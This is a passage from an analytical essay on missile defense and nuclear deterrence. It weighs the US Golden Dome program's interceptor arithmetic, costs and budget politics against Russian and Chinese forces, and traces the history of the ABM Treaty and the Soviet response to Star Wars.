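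China's 100 shorter-range warheads are for the DF-26, a ballistic missile with a range of 4,000 km. It needs less speed than an ICBM, so its engines can stop sooner and at a lower altitude, which makes it harder to intercept. China's bombers also carry a ballistic missile, which interceptors might be able to reach for a short time after its release. Neither weapon threatens the US mainland.

### Missiles from submarines

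A submarine can launch its missiles from almost anywhere in the ocean. On October 28, 2026, a Russian submarine submerged in the Sea of Okhotsk, off Russia's Pacific coast, fired a Bulava missile at a test range on the far side of the country, according to *Nuclear-capable Bulava missile hit target at Cape Kanin* (Nilsen, 2026).

Orbits chosen for China's silos would not cover most such launches. In the Hami case, the satellites travel no farther north than 42.9°, and their interceptors could reach only about 6° beyond that. Most of the Sea of Okhotsk and all of the Barents Sea, where Russia's Northern Fleet operates, are farther north. Extending the Hami constellation to 75° north at the same density would raise the number of interceptors from about 27,300 to about 39,000.

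The larger constellation would be quite effective against a single submarine, because a submarine carries few missiles. Each of Russia's 13 missile submarines holds 16, and each of China's six holds 12. If the missiles burned for 190 seconds, like those at Hami, and the defender fired after 30 seconds, about 100 interceptors could reach them, or about six for each missile on a Russian submarine.

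Submarine missiles may burn for less time than that, partly because a missile fired from close to its target needs less speed. With a 130-second burn, about 39 interceptors would be within reach, and with a 100-second burn, about 19. The interceptors also need time to accelerate and descend 100 km, which would reduce the 19 to about ten, too few to stop 16 missiles launched together. But a submarine launches its missiles one after another, which gives more interceptors time to arrive.

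Several submarines firing from the same waters could still overwhelm the defense, since seven Russian submarines carry 112 missiles. But submarines are safest when they are spread out, and a first strike would probably destroy those in port. The survivors would then retaliate in small, scattered salvos, which are the easiest for a worldwide constellation to stop. A constellation dense enough to stop missiles from China's silos would therefore also weaken a country's submarine force, which is usually the safest part of its arsenal. Intercepting one Bulava, Russia's submarine-launched missile, would probably stop four warheads.

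### Glide vehicles and warheads in orbit

A hypersonic glide vehicle is launched on a missile, separates from it, and then glides and turns in the upper atmosphere instead of coasting through space. In 2018, President Putin presented Russia's version, Avangard, as impossible to intercept. Russia says it flies at more than 20 times the speed of sound, but nobody has independently verified this, according to *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?* (Cole, 2026).

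Avangard is as vulnerable as any other warhead while its booster burns. Russia has put it on a small number of SS-19s, an old liquid-fuel ICBM, at Dombarovsky. Interceptors covering that silo field could attack these missiles the same way they would attack a Sarmat.

After a glide vehicle separates from its booster, the same interceptors could do very little. Their infrared sensors and small thrusters work best in a vacuum. At several kilometers per second, even thin air would heat the sensor's window enough to blind it and would push the interceptor off course. A defender would need a different interceptor that has a heat shield and can turn more sharply. Sherman reports that Harrison priced constellations for intercepting glide vehicles separately from those for the boost phase. The Pentagon is also developing a ship-launched interceptor for glide vehicles, but the Arms Control Association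 notes that it is not due until 2035.

An orbital bombardment system sends a warhead into low orbit and later slows it with a small rocket so that it falls on its target. The Soviet Union fielded one during the Cold War. Such a weapon can approach the United States from the south, avoiding radars and interceptors that face north. The commander of Russia's missile forces has said that the Sarmat missile can also fly over the South Pole.

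The direction from which a warhead approaches its target makes no difference to an interceptor that strikes over the launch site. A rocket that carries a warhead into orbit must also reach a higher speed than an ICBM, so its engines will usually burn for longer, giving interceptors more time to reach it. Once the engines stop, the remaining target is a small, cold warhead, and interceptors built only for the boost phase might lack a sensor that can find it. The final braking burn would probably be too short for them to intercept it then.

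A country could also put a nuclear weapon in orbit before a crisis. To stop it, the defender would have to shoot down what looked like an ordinary satellite launch in peacetime. In November 2026, Cole mentioned German intelligence reports that Russia could deploy a nuclear weapon in space within two months, which the Kremlin denied.

### Bombers and cruise missiles

Russia has about 60 heavy bombers and the United States has 65, according to Kristensen and Korda. Most of them carry cruise missiles, which fly through the atmosphere like small aircraft. An orbital interceptor would have to survive descent into dense air and then find a target with no large rocket plume. The Congressional Budget Office's design assigned cruise missile defense to 35 regional sites that would use ground-based weapons such as Patriot, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion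 Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

Russian bombers can attack American cities from far away. A Russian commander said in 2023 that a new cruise missile for the Tu-160 had a range of over 6,500 km. But the bombers would be easy to destroy in a first strike. They do not normally carry nuclear weapons, and arming them would take hours or days. On June 1, 2025, Ukrainian drones destroyed seven Tu-95s at two bases, as Kristensen and colleagues confirmed from satellite images.

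Cruise missiles on submarines are a better means of retaliation, because submarines at sea could survive a first strike. Militarnyi's *Russia Receives Nuclear Submarine Perm, First Standard Carrier of Zircon Missiles* (2026) reports that the Russian navy commissioned the *Perm* in November 2026 and assigned it to the Pacific Fleet. Its Zircon missiles can carry nuclear warheads, and Russia has fired conventional versions at Ukraine since 2024. Outsiders do not know how many nuclear warheads Russia would put on such submarines. The warheads would come from its stockpile of about 1,794 shorter-range weapons, which also supplies aircraft, ground-launched missiles and air defenses.

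### Poseidon and Burevestnik

Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia designed to cross an ocean and destroy a coastal target with a nuclear warhead of possibly several megatons. It is about 20 meters long and may reach 110 to 130 km per hour, according to 凤凰网's *俄军“波塞冬”核动力无人潜航器试验推进 “哈巴罗夫斯克”号核潜艇已出海测试* (2026), a Chinese news report. At 120 km per hour, it would need nearly two days to travel the roughly 5,000 km from its planned base in Kamchatka to the US west coast, which is slow for a first strike but fast enough for retaliation.

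Russia tested Poseidon in late October 2025, and Putin announced a week later that it was ready for deployment. In March 2026, Kristensen and colleagues did not believe it was operational. The submarine *Belgorod*, which can reportedly carry six, has been in service since 2022. A second carrier, the *Khabarovsk*, was on its first sea trials in August 2026 (Nilsen 2026, *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*). Russia was still testing the torpedo in October, when 凤凰网 reported that the *Khabarovsk* might enter service in one or two years. Russian experts expected the first Poseidons to go on combat patrol before 2030.

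Burevestnik is a cruise missile powered by a small nuclear reactor, which would let it take long detours around air defenses. Its tests have mostly failed, and a 2019 accident during an effort to recover a missile from the sea killed several people. Russia said that in October 2025 a Burevestnik flew 14,000 km in about 15 hours, an average of about 930 km per hour. That is about as fast as an airliner, so defenders could shoot it down with fighters or ground-based missiles if they found it.

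Kristensen and Korda think Russia is probably several years from deploying the Burevestnik cruise missile. Russia is building a site with nine launch pads north of Moscow, but in March 2026 it had finished only four of the nine launcher garages. In August, two Russian aircraft that track missile tests arrived on the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya, which may have meant that another test flight was close, according to The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026).

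### Smuggled weapons

A country could also deliver a nuclear weapon without a missile or aircraft. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay on AI and nuclear deterrence, points out that agents could smuggle a weapon into the target country and hide it there before a war. No missile defense would stop a weapon delivered this way.

Smuggling is a poor basis for deterrence, however. A hidden weapon deters only if the other side knows or suspects it exists, and the other side would then search for it. Finding it could itself cause a war. The government that hid it would also have to trust a few agents abroad with a nuclear weapon for years, and be able to send them orders after its capital had been destroyed. Smuggling is more plausible as a last resort for a country that has lost confidence in its missiles.

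### The case for striking in midcourse

Some advocates of orbital defense would prefer to hit warheads during midcourse. Mike Griffin argued in 2025 that physics and budgets would determine which kind of orbital interceptor was feasible, and he considered midcourse the easiest. The case for midcourse interception is stronger if boost-phase interceptors turn out to be unaffordable, as General Guetlein has said they might.

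The main advantage is that interceptors have more time to reach their targets. An interceptor that flies at 4 km per second for ten minutes covers 2,400 km, compared with 640 km in the Hami case. By the averaging formula, about one interceptor in 19 would then be within reach, instead of one in 248. If each of the 110 missiles at Hami carried one warhead and no decoys, the defender would need about 2,100 interceptors rather than 27,300. In Harrison's estimates, the reduction is smaller, at about 60 percent.

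A midcourse defense would also give commanders minutes to decide whether to fire, and perhaps time for a second shot after a miss. Missiles with fast-burn engines would not defeat it, because their warheads would still have to coast through space.

Decoys could cancel the whole saving. If each missile at Hami released 12 decoys that the defender could not tell from the warhead, the defender would have to hit 1,430 objects instead of 110 and would again need about 27,000 interceptors. Twelve is not many for balloon decoys, which weigh far less than a warhead. Even the old SS-18 appears to have room for decoys. A 2022 Russian video showed 14 places on its final stage, and Kristensen and colleagues believe that ten are for warheads and four for decoys.

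The Arms Control Association wrote in 2025 that defenses still could not reliably distinguish warheads from decoys. Better sensors might help, but the attacker can also make them harder to tell apart, for example by heating the decoys or by hiding the warhead inside a balloon that looks like the decoys.

There is also less reason to put midcourse interceptors in space. A warhead coasts for 20 minutes or more, long enough for a rocket from Alaska to reach it, and every interceptor at a ground site is available when an attack comes. The Budget Office's design therefore assigns midcourse interception to 180 interceptors at three ground sites, with shorter-range interceptors behind them. Midcourse interceptors in orbit could strike earlier and cover approaches from the south, but these advantages would have to be worth the cost of the many satellites still out of range. Orbiting midcourse interceptors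 would be no better than boost-phase interceptors against bombers, cruise missiles and torpedoes.

### What a perfect boost-phase layer would leave

If boost-phase interceptors destroyed every ICBM and submarine-launched ballistic missile, Russia would still have the 200 warheads at its bomber bases, or 11 percent of its deployed warheads. With time to prepare, it could take the rest of its bomber weapons out of storage and have about 586, or 27 percent of the enlarged force. The United States would keep 400 warheads, or 23 percent of its deployed warheads, though a quarter of those 400 are short-range bombs in Europe.

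If the interceptors stopped every ballistic missile, China would keep only 20 of its 601 assigned warheads, or 3 percent. If they missed every DF-26, it would keep 120, or 20 percent. All 481 of its warheads with intercontinental range are on ballistic missiles, so in either case none of the remaining warheads could reach the US mainland except by unconventional means. China is therefore much more vulnerable to such a defense than Russia, at least until it has a longer-range bomber.

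A first strike would change the Russian figure most. Russia keeps its 200 deployed bomber weapons at two bases, and an attacker would target both. If no bombers escaped, Russia would have to rely on cruise missiles aboard submarines already at sea and, once it is ready, on the Poseidon torpedo. One *Khabarovsk* submarine carrying six Poseidons could threaten six coastal cities.

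## What is Golden Dome building, and what is it meant to stop?

The order that began Golden Dome called for a defense against almost every nuclear weapon in the Russian and Chinese arsenals, apart from torpedoes and smuggled bombs. As of December 2026, the program is much narrower. Its first stage will link existing sensors and interceptors through a new command network, and the program's director has said that boost-phase interceptors will go into production only if they are affordable.

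### From any attack to a limited one

Trump signed the order on January 27, 2025. *The Iron Dome for America* (Federal Register, 2025) commits the United States to defend its citizens and critical infrastructure against "any foreign aerial attack". It lists ballistic, hypersonic and advanced cruise missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", a phrase that covers Russia and China as well as smaller states such as North Korea. The order gave the defense secretary 60 days to deliver a plan for large numbers of space-based interceptors to hit missiles in their boost phase, and for ways to destroy missiles before launch.

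The order also says the US will "guarantee" its second strike. A country that achieved both aims could retaliate against any attacker and block any missile or aircraft retaliation against itself. A more modest passage calls for a list of places to defend "progressively" against nuclear attacks on cities, which implies that protection would start in a few locations and spread.

Trump announced a design for Golden Dome on May 20, 2025. He said it would cost $175 billion, take about three years and have a success rate "very close to a hundred percent", according to the transcript, *Remarks on United States Missile Defense and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025). When a reporter asked whether military commanders had requested the system, Trump said he had suggested it and they loved the idea.

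The price and schedule have since grown. In his written testimony to the Senate, *Fiscal Year 2027 Missile Defense Activities*, Guetlein (2026) put the total at about $185 billion through 2035, seven years after the date Trump gave.

The Pentagon disclosed little about what this money would buy until September 17, 2026, when General Guetlein told a conference in Ohio that the priority was "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack against the homeland". A decapitation strike is a surprise attack on the leaders who would order retaliation. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes the speech as the Pentagon's first public account of how it realistically plans to carry out the order.

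| | Threat | Completion | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, January 2025 | Any aerial attack, including from Russia and China | No date | No figure |
| Trump, May 2025 | All missiles, with almost 100 percent success | About 2028 | $175 billion |
| Guetlein, first stage | Decapitation strike or rogue-state attack | 2028 | Part of $185 billion |
| Guetlein, second stage | No published attack size | 2035 | $185 billion for both stages |

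The first stage relies on existing weapons. By August 2026 the program had run its first large tests, which checked software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). For the second stage, Guetlein mentioned new sensors and communications, quantum technology and directed energy, which includes lasers. The Strategic Defense Initiative set lasers aside in the 1980s as too immature.

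### How far this is from canceling retaliation

The first stage would do little to reduce a major power's second strike. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* reports that the United States has 44 ground-based interceptors against ICBMs. If a US counterforce strike destroyed 90 percent of Russia's 1,796 deployed warheads, about 180 would remain. If the United States fired two interceptors at each warhead, it could engage only 22. Other defenses might stop a few more, but Russia would still have far more than the ten or so warheads that would probably be enough to deter.

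A decapitation strike would be easier to defend against. It needs only a few warheads, aimed at a small number of places such as Washington and the main command posts, so the defender could concentrate its interceptors there. But a submarine close to the coast could carry out such a strike within minutes, possibly with cruise missiles that no boost-phase interceptor can reach. Defending against such an attack probably depends more on radars and short-range interceptors around Washington than on satellites.

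The second stage is harder to judge because Guetlein has not said how many missiles it should stop. In his testimony, he described "scalable defenses" against Russia and China too. The budget sets a rough upper limit on the orbital part. At the Congressional Budget Office's average price of $22 million per satellite, the full $185 billion would buy about 8,400 satellites, roughly the number in the constellation the office designed to counter ten missiles. They would last about five years, and no money would be left for radars or ground-based interceptors.

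At $4.3 million each, the very low price Stein and colleagues used, the same sum would buy about 43,000 satellites. That is roughly enough to counter the missiles in China's 320 desert silos if every interceptor worked. The program could therefore threaten a large part of China's force within its budget only if interceptors were extraordinarily cheap, and it would still have to replace them every few years.

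Todd Harrison told Defense One that $185 billion would pay for an "incremental improvement" over today's defenses. Defense One's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* describes a design that Harrison priced at roughly $1 trillion over two decades. That design could stop five missiles in the boost phase, 50 hypersonic weapons while they glide and 50 warheads in midcourse, with additional batteries on the ground. The Pentagon also funds missile defense outside Golden Dome, including through a $68 billion request in its regular 2027 budget.

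### The interceptor competition

The Space Force signed 20 agreements with 12 companies in late 2025 and early 2026, according to Space Systems Command's *Space Force's Space Based Interceptor Program*. The agreements are worth up to $3.2 billion. The companies listed in DefenseScoop's *Space Force names 12 companies to develop Golden Dome's space-based interceptors* (2026) include established contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, newer firms such as SpaceX and Anduril, and Booz Allen Hamilton, which proposed Brilliant Swarms. The Space Force wants interceptors that can hit missiles in the boost phase and midcourse, and hypersonic weapons as they glide.

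Companies earn prizes by passing four milestones. The table combines the Arms Control Association's account with the prize pools for boost-phase designs reported in Flying's *Space Force Awards Early Golden Dome Contracts*. The prize pools may have changed since then.

| Milestone | Task | Date | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground test | Test components, such as data links and propulsion | All 12 passed by August 2026 | Up to $150 million in total |
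| First flight test | Send an interceptor to a chosen point in space | From 2027 | $126 million per successful team, plus $40 million for the first |
| Second flight test | No public details | No public date | $340 million in total, up to $125 million for the best |
| Intercept test | Intercept a target | By June 2029 | No public figure |

The results so far are weak evidence of whether the interceptors will work. Ground-test requirements differed among the companies, and Guetlein described the first milestone as settling the design and testing components. According to the Arms Control Association, the first flight test does not require a target. The failed Brilliant Pebbles flight of 1992 had a harder goal because it included a target.

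The Space Force also plans to demonstrate an interceptor working with the rest of Golden Dome by 2028, possibly before any company has attempted the final intercept. Guetlein would not tell Breaking Defense (2026) whether the tests would use live or simulated targets. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security, told Scientific American that she expected the Pentagon to "test something" in 2028 to check the box.

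The Arms Control Association reported in 2025 that some people in the industry doubt the prizes are large enough. A company may have to spend heavily on a prototype before it wins anything, and the real profit would come from a production contract that the Pentagon may never sign.

Guetlein told lawmakers in April 2026 that boost-phase interceptors would not go into production if they were unaffordable. By May he was discussing an orbital layer only conditionally, and Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* concluded that the interceptors were no longer an intrinsic part of the program. In August he repeated that the decision would depend on cost and on whether companies could build the interceptors in large numbers (Edwards, 2026, *Gen. Michael Guetlein*). Without the interceptors, Golden Dome would lack a component that the executive order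 explicitly required.

The Pentagon has not published a price that it would consider affordable, but Guetlein's testimony sets a demanding goal that amounts to passing Nitze's test. Passing it at Hami would require satellites that cost about $42,000 each, roughly a hundredth of the $4.3 million estimate. A defense sized for North Korea could fail the test and still be worth buying, but the Pentagon would then need another standard for deciding when the price was too high.

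Harrison argues that Congress should stop paying for the prototypes, because no test can change the orbital mechanics that make the constellation so large. He is right about the orbital mechanics, but the competition could still settle how much a working interceptor weighs and costs, and uncertainty about those figures accounts for much of the disagreement between the Pentagon and its critics. The prizes also cost little compared with a constellation. The $5.6 billion Congress has provided for the interceptor program would buy about 255 finished satellites at the Budget Office's price, and on average only one of them would be within reach of Hami at any moment.

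### An uncertain budget

Most of Golden Dome's money has come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority. Congress used it in July 2025 to provide about $24 billion for missile defense, and Guetlein counts $22.9 billion of that toward Golden Dome. Six months later, appropriators were still waiting for a spending plan, a deployment schedule and a final design, according to Federal News Network's *Golden Dome got $23 billion* (2026).

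For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $17.5 billion but put only $398 million in the regular budget. The remaining $17.1 billion depended on a second reconciliation bill. The House spending bill included only the $398 million, according to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. In August, Guetlein warned that "there is no Golden Dome" unless Congress made the funding a priority, as Novelly (2026) reported in *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, has since said that a $350 billion reconciliation bill is "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

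In November, Senate appropriators proposed a bill that would add $9.4 billion to the regular budget, bringing the total to about $9.8 billion, or 56 percent of the request. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that the bill would also abolish the program's separate fund and require an independent cost estimate within 90 days of enactment.

Congress had not settled the matter by late November, and a stopgap law was limiting what the Pentagon could spend. The White House asked lawmakers to let Golden Dome spend $5 billion more in the meantime, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed*. Marcia Holmes, the program's deputy director, said she was not worried, because the program had already committed all its 2026 money to contracts.

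The later years look harder to fund. The administration plans to spend $79 billion on the Golden Dome account from 2027 to 2031. With the $22.9 billion already provided, that would leave about $83 billion of the $185 billion for the last four years, or nearly $21 billion a year. Future presidents and Congresses would have to pay more each year than this administration has requested for 2027, for a program that was Trump's idea and may have produced little by the time he leaves office.

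### The case for a limited shield

Supporters of Golden Dome mostly defend it as a way to deter limited attacks. Peters of the Heritage Foundation imagines China or Russia losing a conventional war and firing a few nuclear or conventional missiles at targets in the United States. The attack would be large enough to frighten American leaders into a settlement but too small to provoke massive retaliation. If the United States could stop 100 missiles, an attacker would have to fire more than that to be confident of success. An attack of that size would almost certainly bring the retaliation the attacker wanted to avoid.

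This argument holds even if the defense is imperfect. If an attacker fired 12 single-warhead missiles and the defense had an independent 90 percent chance of stopping each, the attacker would have a 72 percent chance of landing at least one. But the attacker could not predict which target it would hit, or whether it would hit anything. Guetlein similarly writes in his testimony that each new capability "increases doubt" in a potential attacker's mind.

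An attacker has to believe in advance that a limited attack will work, so doubt about the outcome is enough to discourage one. But that doubt would not free the United States from Russian or Chinese retaliation, because American leaders would need to be confident that the defense would stop it.

The order also explicitly mentions protecting the US second strike. An attacker trying to disarm the United States has to destroy nearly all its weapons, so even a defense that lets some missiles through can help if it saves enough weapons to retaliate. But submarines carry more than half of the deployed US warheads, and the submarines at sea are already very hard to find. The leaders and communications needed to launch a retaliatory strike are more vulnerable, so Guetlein's emphasis on decapitation is reasonable.

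The weakness in Peters's case is that it needs a large defense, and the first stage will be able to stop far fewer than 100 ICBMs. An attacker who wanted to use a limited nuclear strike as a signal could also launch a cruise missile from a submarine, so a shield against coercion would need strong defenses near the attacker's targets as well as interceptors in orbit.

### Secret designs and unclear aims

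Critics object that nobody outside the government can compare the program's price with what it is supposed to do. The Pentagon has not published the "defined architecture" it says it has. David Mosher, who directs national security analysis at the Congressional Budget Office, said in August 2026 that the Pentagon had refused the office's requests for briefings. Analysts therefore cannot correct the outside estimates that Guetlein rejects.

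Lawmakers who want the program to succeed have made the same complaint. Senator Deb Fischer, who chairs the Senate subcommittee on strategic forces, has urged Golden Dome's backers to give Congress more information, according to Defense Daily's *Fischer Says Golden Dome Boosters Need To Increase Capitol Hill Support*. The Senate appropriators who asked for an independent cost estimate also say they support the program.

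The Space Force cites operational security for its secrecy. It has good reason to hide how an interceptor's sensors work or how the interceptor would respond to decoys, but less reason to hide how many missiles the system should stop or what price would be too high. Russia and China could count the satellites once they were in orbit, and a shield meant to deter rivals by making them doubt that an attack would succeed works only if they believe it has some capability.

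The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argued in May 2026 that the Pentagon and Congress first had to agree on a goal and an affordable cost. It thought the 2028 deadline could force bad choices, because a new strategic system would almost certainly not be operational by then. Guetlein's September speech partly answers this criticism, since the first stage depends on existing weapons, but it still applies to the orbital interceptors.

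The Atlantic Council also pointed out that the Budget Office's $1.2 trillion estimate leaves out the cost of protecting the satellites from attack. The Space Force has requested $22 billion for 2027 to secure its operations in space generally, and thousands of interceptors would give it more to defend.

Harrison would rather spend the interceptor money on more ground-based interceptors and drone defenses, which the United States could use wherever it needed them. The Pentagon's narrower aims strengthen his argument, because defending Washington and stopping a few North Korean missiles do not obviously require weapons in orbit. The best remaining reason for orbital weapons is that they would avoid the decoys that could defeat ground-based interceptors even in a small attack. Whether that advantage is worth the money depends on the price the competition produces and how soon North Korea's missiles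 burn out.

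## Could a leaky shield still threaten deterrence, and how do rivals respond?

A shield too weak to stop a full Russian or Chinese attack might still stop most of the missiles that survived a counterforce strike. It would face fewer missiles, and crews who had lost contact with their commanders might fire them a few at a time. Moric calls this role "mopping-up".

US intelligence agencies applied this reasoning to the Soviet Union in 1983. According to Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, they estimated that Soviet leaders would probably lack confidence in their missile defenses against a full US attack, but would value them against US retaliation already weakened by a Soviet first strike. Moscow saw Reagan's program the same way and accused the United States of trying to prevent Soviet retaliation after a US first strike.

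### A first strike and a shield together

Suppose a country has 600 warheads, about as many as China. A first strike destroys 90 percent of them, and the attacker's shield intercepts 80 percent of the rest. The number that arrive is

arriving warheads = total × (1 − share destroyed on the ground) × (1 − share intercepted)

or 600 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 12. Without the first strike, 120 warheads would get past the same shield. Without the shield, 60 would survive the first strike and arrive.

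The formula assumes that the shield stops the same share of any attack. In practice, a defender has a limited number of interceptors within reach. The last column below assumes that the shield can engage at most 60 warheads, so all the others arrive.

| Share destroyed by the first strike | Warheads surviving | Arriving if the shield always stops 80 percent | Arriving if the shield can engage only 60 |
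|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| 90 percent | 60 | 12 | 12 |
| 85 percent | 90 | 18 | 42 |
| 80 percent | 120 | 24 | 72 |
| No first strike | 600 | 120 | 552 |

When interceptors are limited, a slightly less effective first strike lets many more warheads through. If the strike destroys 85 percent of the warheads instead of 90 percent, 42 arrive instead of 12.

A few submarines would make a similar difference. If three Chinese submarines with 12 warheads each escaped along with the 60 surviving warheads, the number arriving would rise from 12 to about 19, or to 48 if the shield had no interceptors left for the extra warheads. One Russian submarine can carry about 64 warheads, more than the 60 survivors in the original example.

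Twelve is also only an average. If each interception succeeds or fails independently, the chance of stopping all 60 surviving warheads is less than two in a million. Even if the first strike destroyed 99 percent of the warheads and left six, at least one would get past the shield about three times in four.

### How good could a first strike be?

In *The End of MAD?*, the political scientists Lieber and Press (2006) concluded from a model of nuclear war that the United States might soon be able to disarm both Russia and China by striking first, a position they called nuclear primacy. They also argued, according to Notre Dame Magazine's *The world is no longer MAD*, that a limited US missile shield made most sense as an addition to a first strike, because it could stop the few missiles a devastated enemy might still launch.

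Their case depends largely on missile accuracy. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, compares attacks on a Russian silo by two US Minuteman III warheads. In 1985, when half the warheads would have landed within 183 meters of their target, the attack would have had about a 79 percent chance of success. With upgraded guidance, which reduces that distance to about 120 meters, the chance is about 96 percent.

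The improvement cuts the number of surviving silos by about four-fifths. If all 320 of China's desert silos held missiles and were as strong as the Russian silo in Press's calculation, about 67 would survive an attack with 1985 accuracy and 13 would survive one today.

Those 13 missiles are few enough for a small shield to matter. The Congressional Budget Office's design keeps 20 interceptors within reach of a launch site. If each had an 80 percent chance of success, they would stop about 16 of 320 missiles launched together and let about 304 through. Against 13 missiles, the defender could fire two interceptors at each of seven missiles and one at each of the other six, and expect to miss one or two.

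Silos are the easiest targets because the attacker knows where they are. Press argues that drones, undersea vehicles and radar satellites, and computers that can sort their data, are making mobile missiles and submarines easier to find too. He says that during parts of the Cold War the United States was trailing every Soviet submarine, and that Soviet commanders often did not know how exposed they were. Winter-Levy agreed in the 80,000 Hours interview that the US Navy had been good at tracking Soviet submarines, but said it had never been good enough for a disarming first strike. Press acknowledges that outsiders cannot measure the balance precisely at any given moment.

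Critics of the theory doubt that even a very good first strike would be usable. *The End of MAD?* described a strike that would destroy every Russian long-range launcher. *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), a response published on a website about Russian nuclear forces, called primacy a poorly defined and elusive goal. In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, Preble and Ruiz (2026) examined records of four nuclear crises, including the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and the 1969 border conflict between China and the Soviet Union. They found that the leaders had treated nuclear superiority as irrelevant at best. Their paper disputes the political scientist Matthew Kroenig's argument that the side with the better arsenal can get more of what it wants in a crisis.

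President Trump has put the threshold for deterrence at about ten weapons, fewer than the 12 that arrive in the example above. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) quotes him on the size of nuclear arsenals in a television interview from November 19, 2026: "You only need about ten, if you really want to know the truth."

Press notes that some scholars think even a small chance of retaliation will deter, while others want retaliation to be certain enough to restrain a desperate or enraged enemy during a war. Almost every nuclear-armed country has built its forces to meet the second standard. China was long the exception, but it has now changed course.

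A leaky shield would therefore add little to US leaders' power to coerce, because a dozen American cities would still be at stake. But Chinese leaders could not count on that risk to restrain the United States, particularly in a war. If a US president became convinced that a nuclear attack was coming anyway, striking first would be very tempting because, as the table shows, 12 warheads would arrive instead of 120 or more.

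### The ABM Treaty and the Soviet response to Star Wars

Fear of this combination shaped the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. It allowed each country to defend two areas, with up to 100 interceptors per area, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one area. The treaty also banned developing, testing or deploying missile defenses based in space, at sea, in the air or on mobile land launchers.

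According to the treaty's preamble, limits on defenses would help curb the race in offensive weapons and lower the risk of nuclear war. If neither country could block retaliation, neither would need extra missiles to guarantee it.

The first half of that reasoning worked less well than its supporters hoped. Both countries kept adding warheads through the 1970s, mostly by putting several on each missile. Harold Brown, President Jimmy Carter's defense secretary, complained of the Soviets, "When we build, they build, when we stop, they build." The treaty removed one reason for an arms race, but both militaries had others.

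Podvig's study of the Soviet reaction to the Strategic Defense Initiative uses the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Communist Party adviser on the defense industry. In July 1985 the Soviet leadership approved two large research programs, one for missile defenses on the ground and one for defenses and anti-satellite weapons in space. The programs were meant to prepare the country to build a layered defense by 1995 if it had to, but did not commit it to deploying anything.

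Much of this work would probably have gone ahead without Reagan's program. The Skif laser satellite dated from 1976. Kontakt, an anti-satellite rocket for a fighter aircraft, was a response to US tests of a similar weapon in 1984. According to Podvig, the Soviet defense industry saw the American program as a chance to win support for projects it already wanted.

Soviet experts concluded that prototype beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The Soviet Union soon found that it could avoid copying the United States, and concentrated on better missiles and anti-satellite weapons in what was called the "asymmetric response". Podvig found that some of these programs still exist. Stein and colleagues report that senior Chinese diplomats and military specialists later said China would do the same, calling this the "Andropov solution" after the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov.

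The Strategic Defense Initiative did its clearest damage to arms control. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, the Soviet Union offered deep cuts in offensive weapons, then withdrew the offer because Reagan would not limit missile defense research. A year later, the Soviet Union dropped that objection and signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles. Podvig concludes that the initiative complicated these negotiations and did not discourage Soviet investment in missiles.

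### Russia after 2002

President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect the following June. Russia's immediate reaction was mild. President Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, and in May 2002 he and Bush signed a treaty to reduce their deployed long-range warheads.

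Russia did abandon one important agreement, START II. The 1993 treaty, which had not yet entered into force, would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. Russia had made its participation conditional on the ABM Treaty and renounced START II the day after the US withdrew from the ABM Treaty. START II would have prohibited the Sarmat, which can probably carry about ten warheads.

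Peters (2026), in *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, argues that the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty set off no arms race. That is largely right if an arms race means a rapid increase in warheads, because the Russian and US arsenals kept shrinking for years. But Russia also changed the kinds of weapons it built. In a March 2018 speech, Putin presented the Sarmat ballistic missile, the Avangard glide vehicle, the Poseidon torpedo and the Burevestnik cruise missile as answers to the withdrawal and the US defenses that followed.

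The Poseidon and the Burevestnik are the best evidence that missile defense actually helped motivate Russia's new weapons. Both are slow, expensive and hard to build, and a country confident in its ballistic missiles would have little need for them. The Sarmat is weaker evidence, because Russia had to replace its aging SS-18s anyway. Missile defense may still have influenced its design, since it has enough range to approach the United States over the South Pole. After several failures, the Sarmat had its second successful test in May 2026.

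### China's silos

China's buildup is harder to attribute to missile defense, because Zhang's explanation cites both missile defense and fear of US counterforce strikes. China has also tested weapons designed to get around missile defenses, including an orbital bombardment system.

The timing suggests that missile defense alone was not enough to prompt China's buildup. China still had only about 290 warheads in 2019, 17 years after the ABM Treaty ended. The 44 US ground-based interceptors could not have stopped most of a Chinese attack, but they could have mattered if a US first strike had left China with only a few missiles. Chinese planners therefore had reason to worry about US accuracy and interceptors together, and there is not enough evidence to separate their effects.

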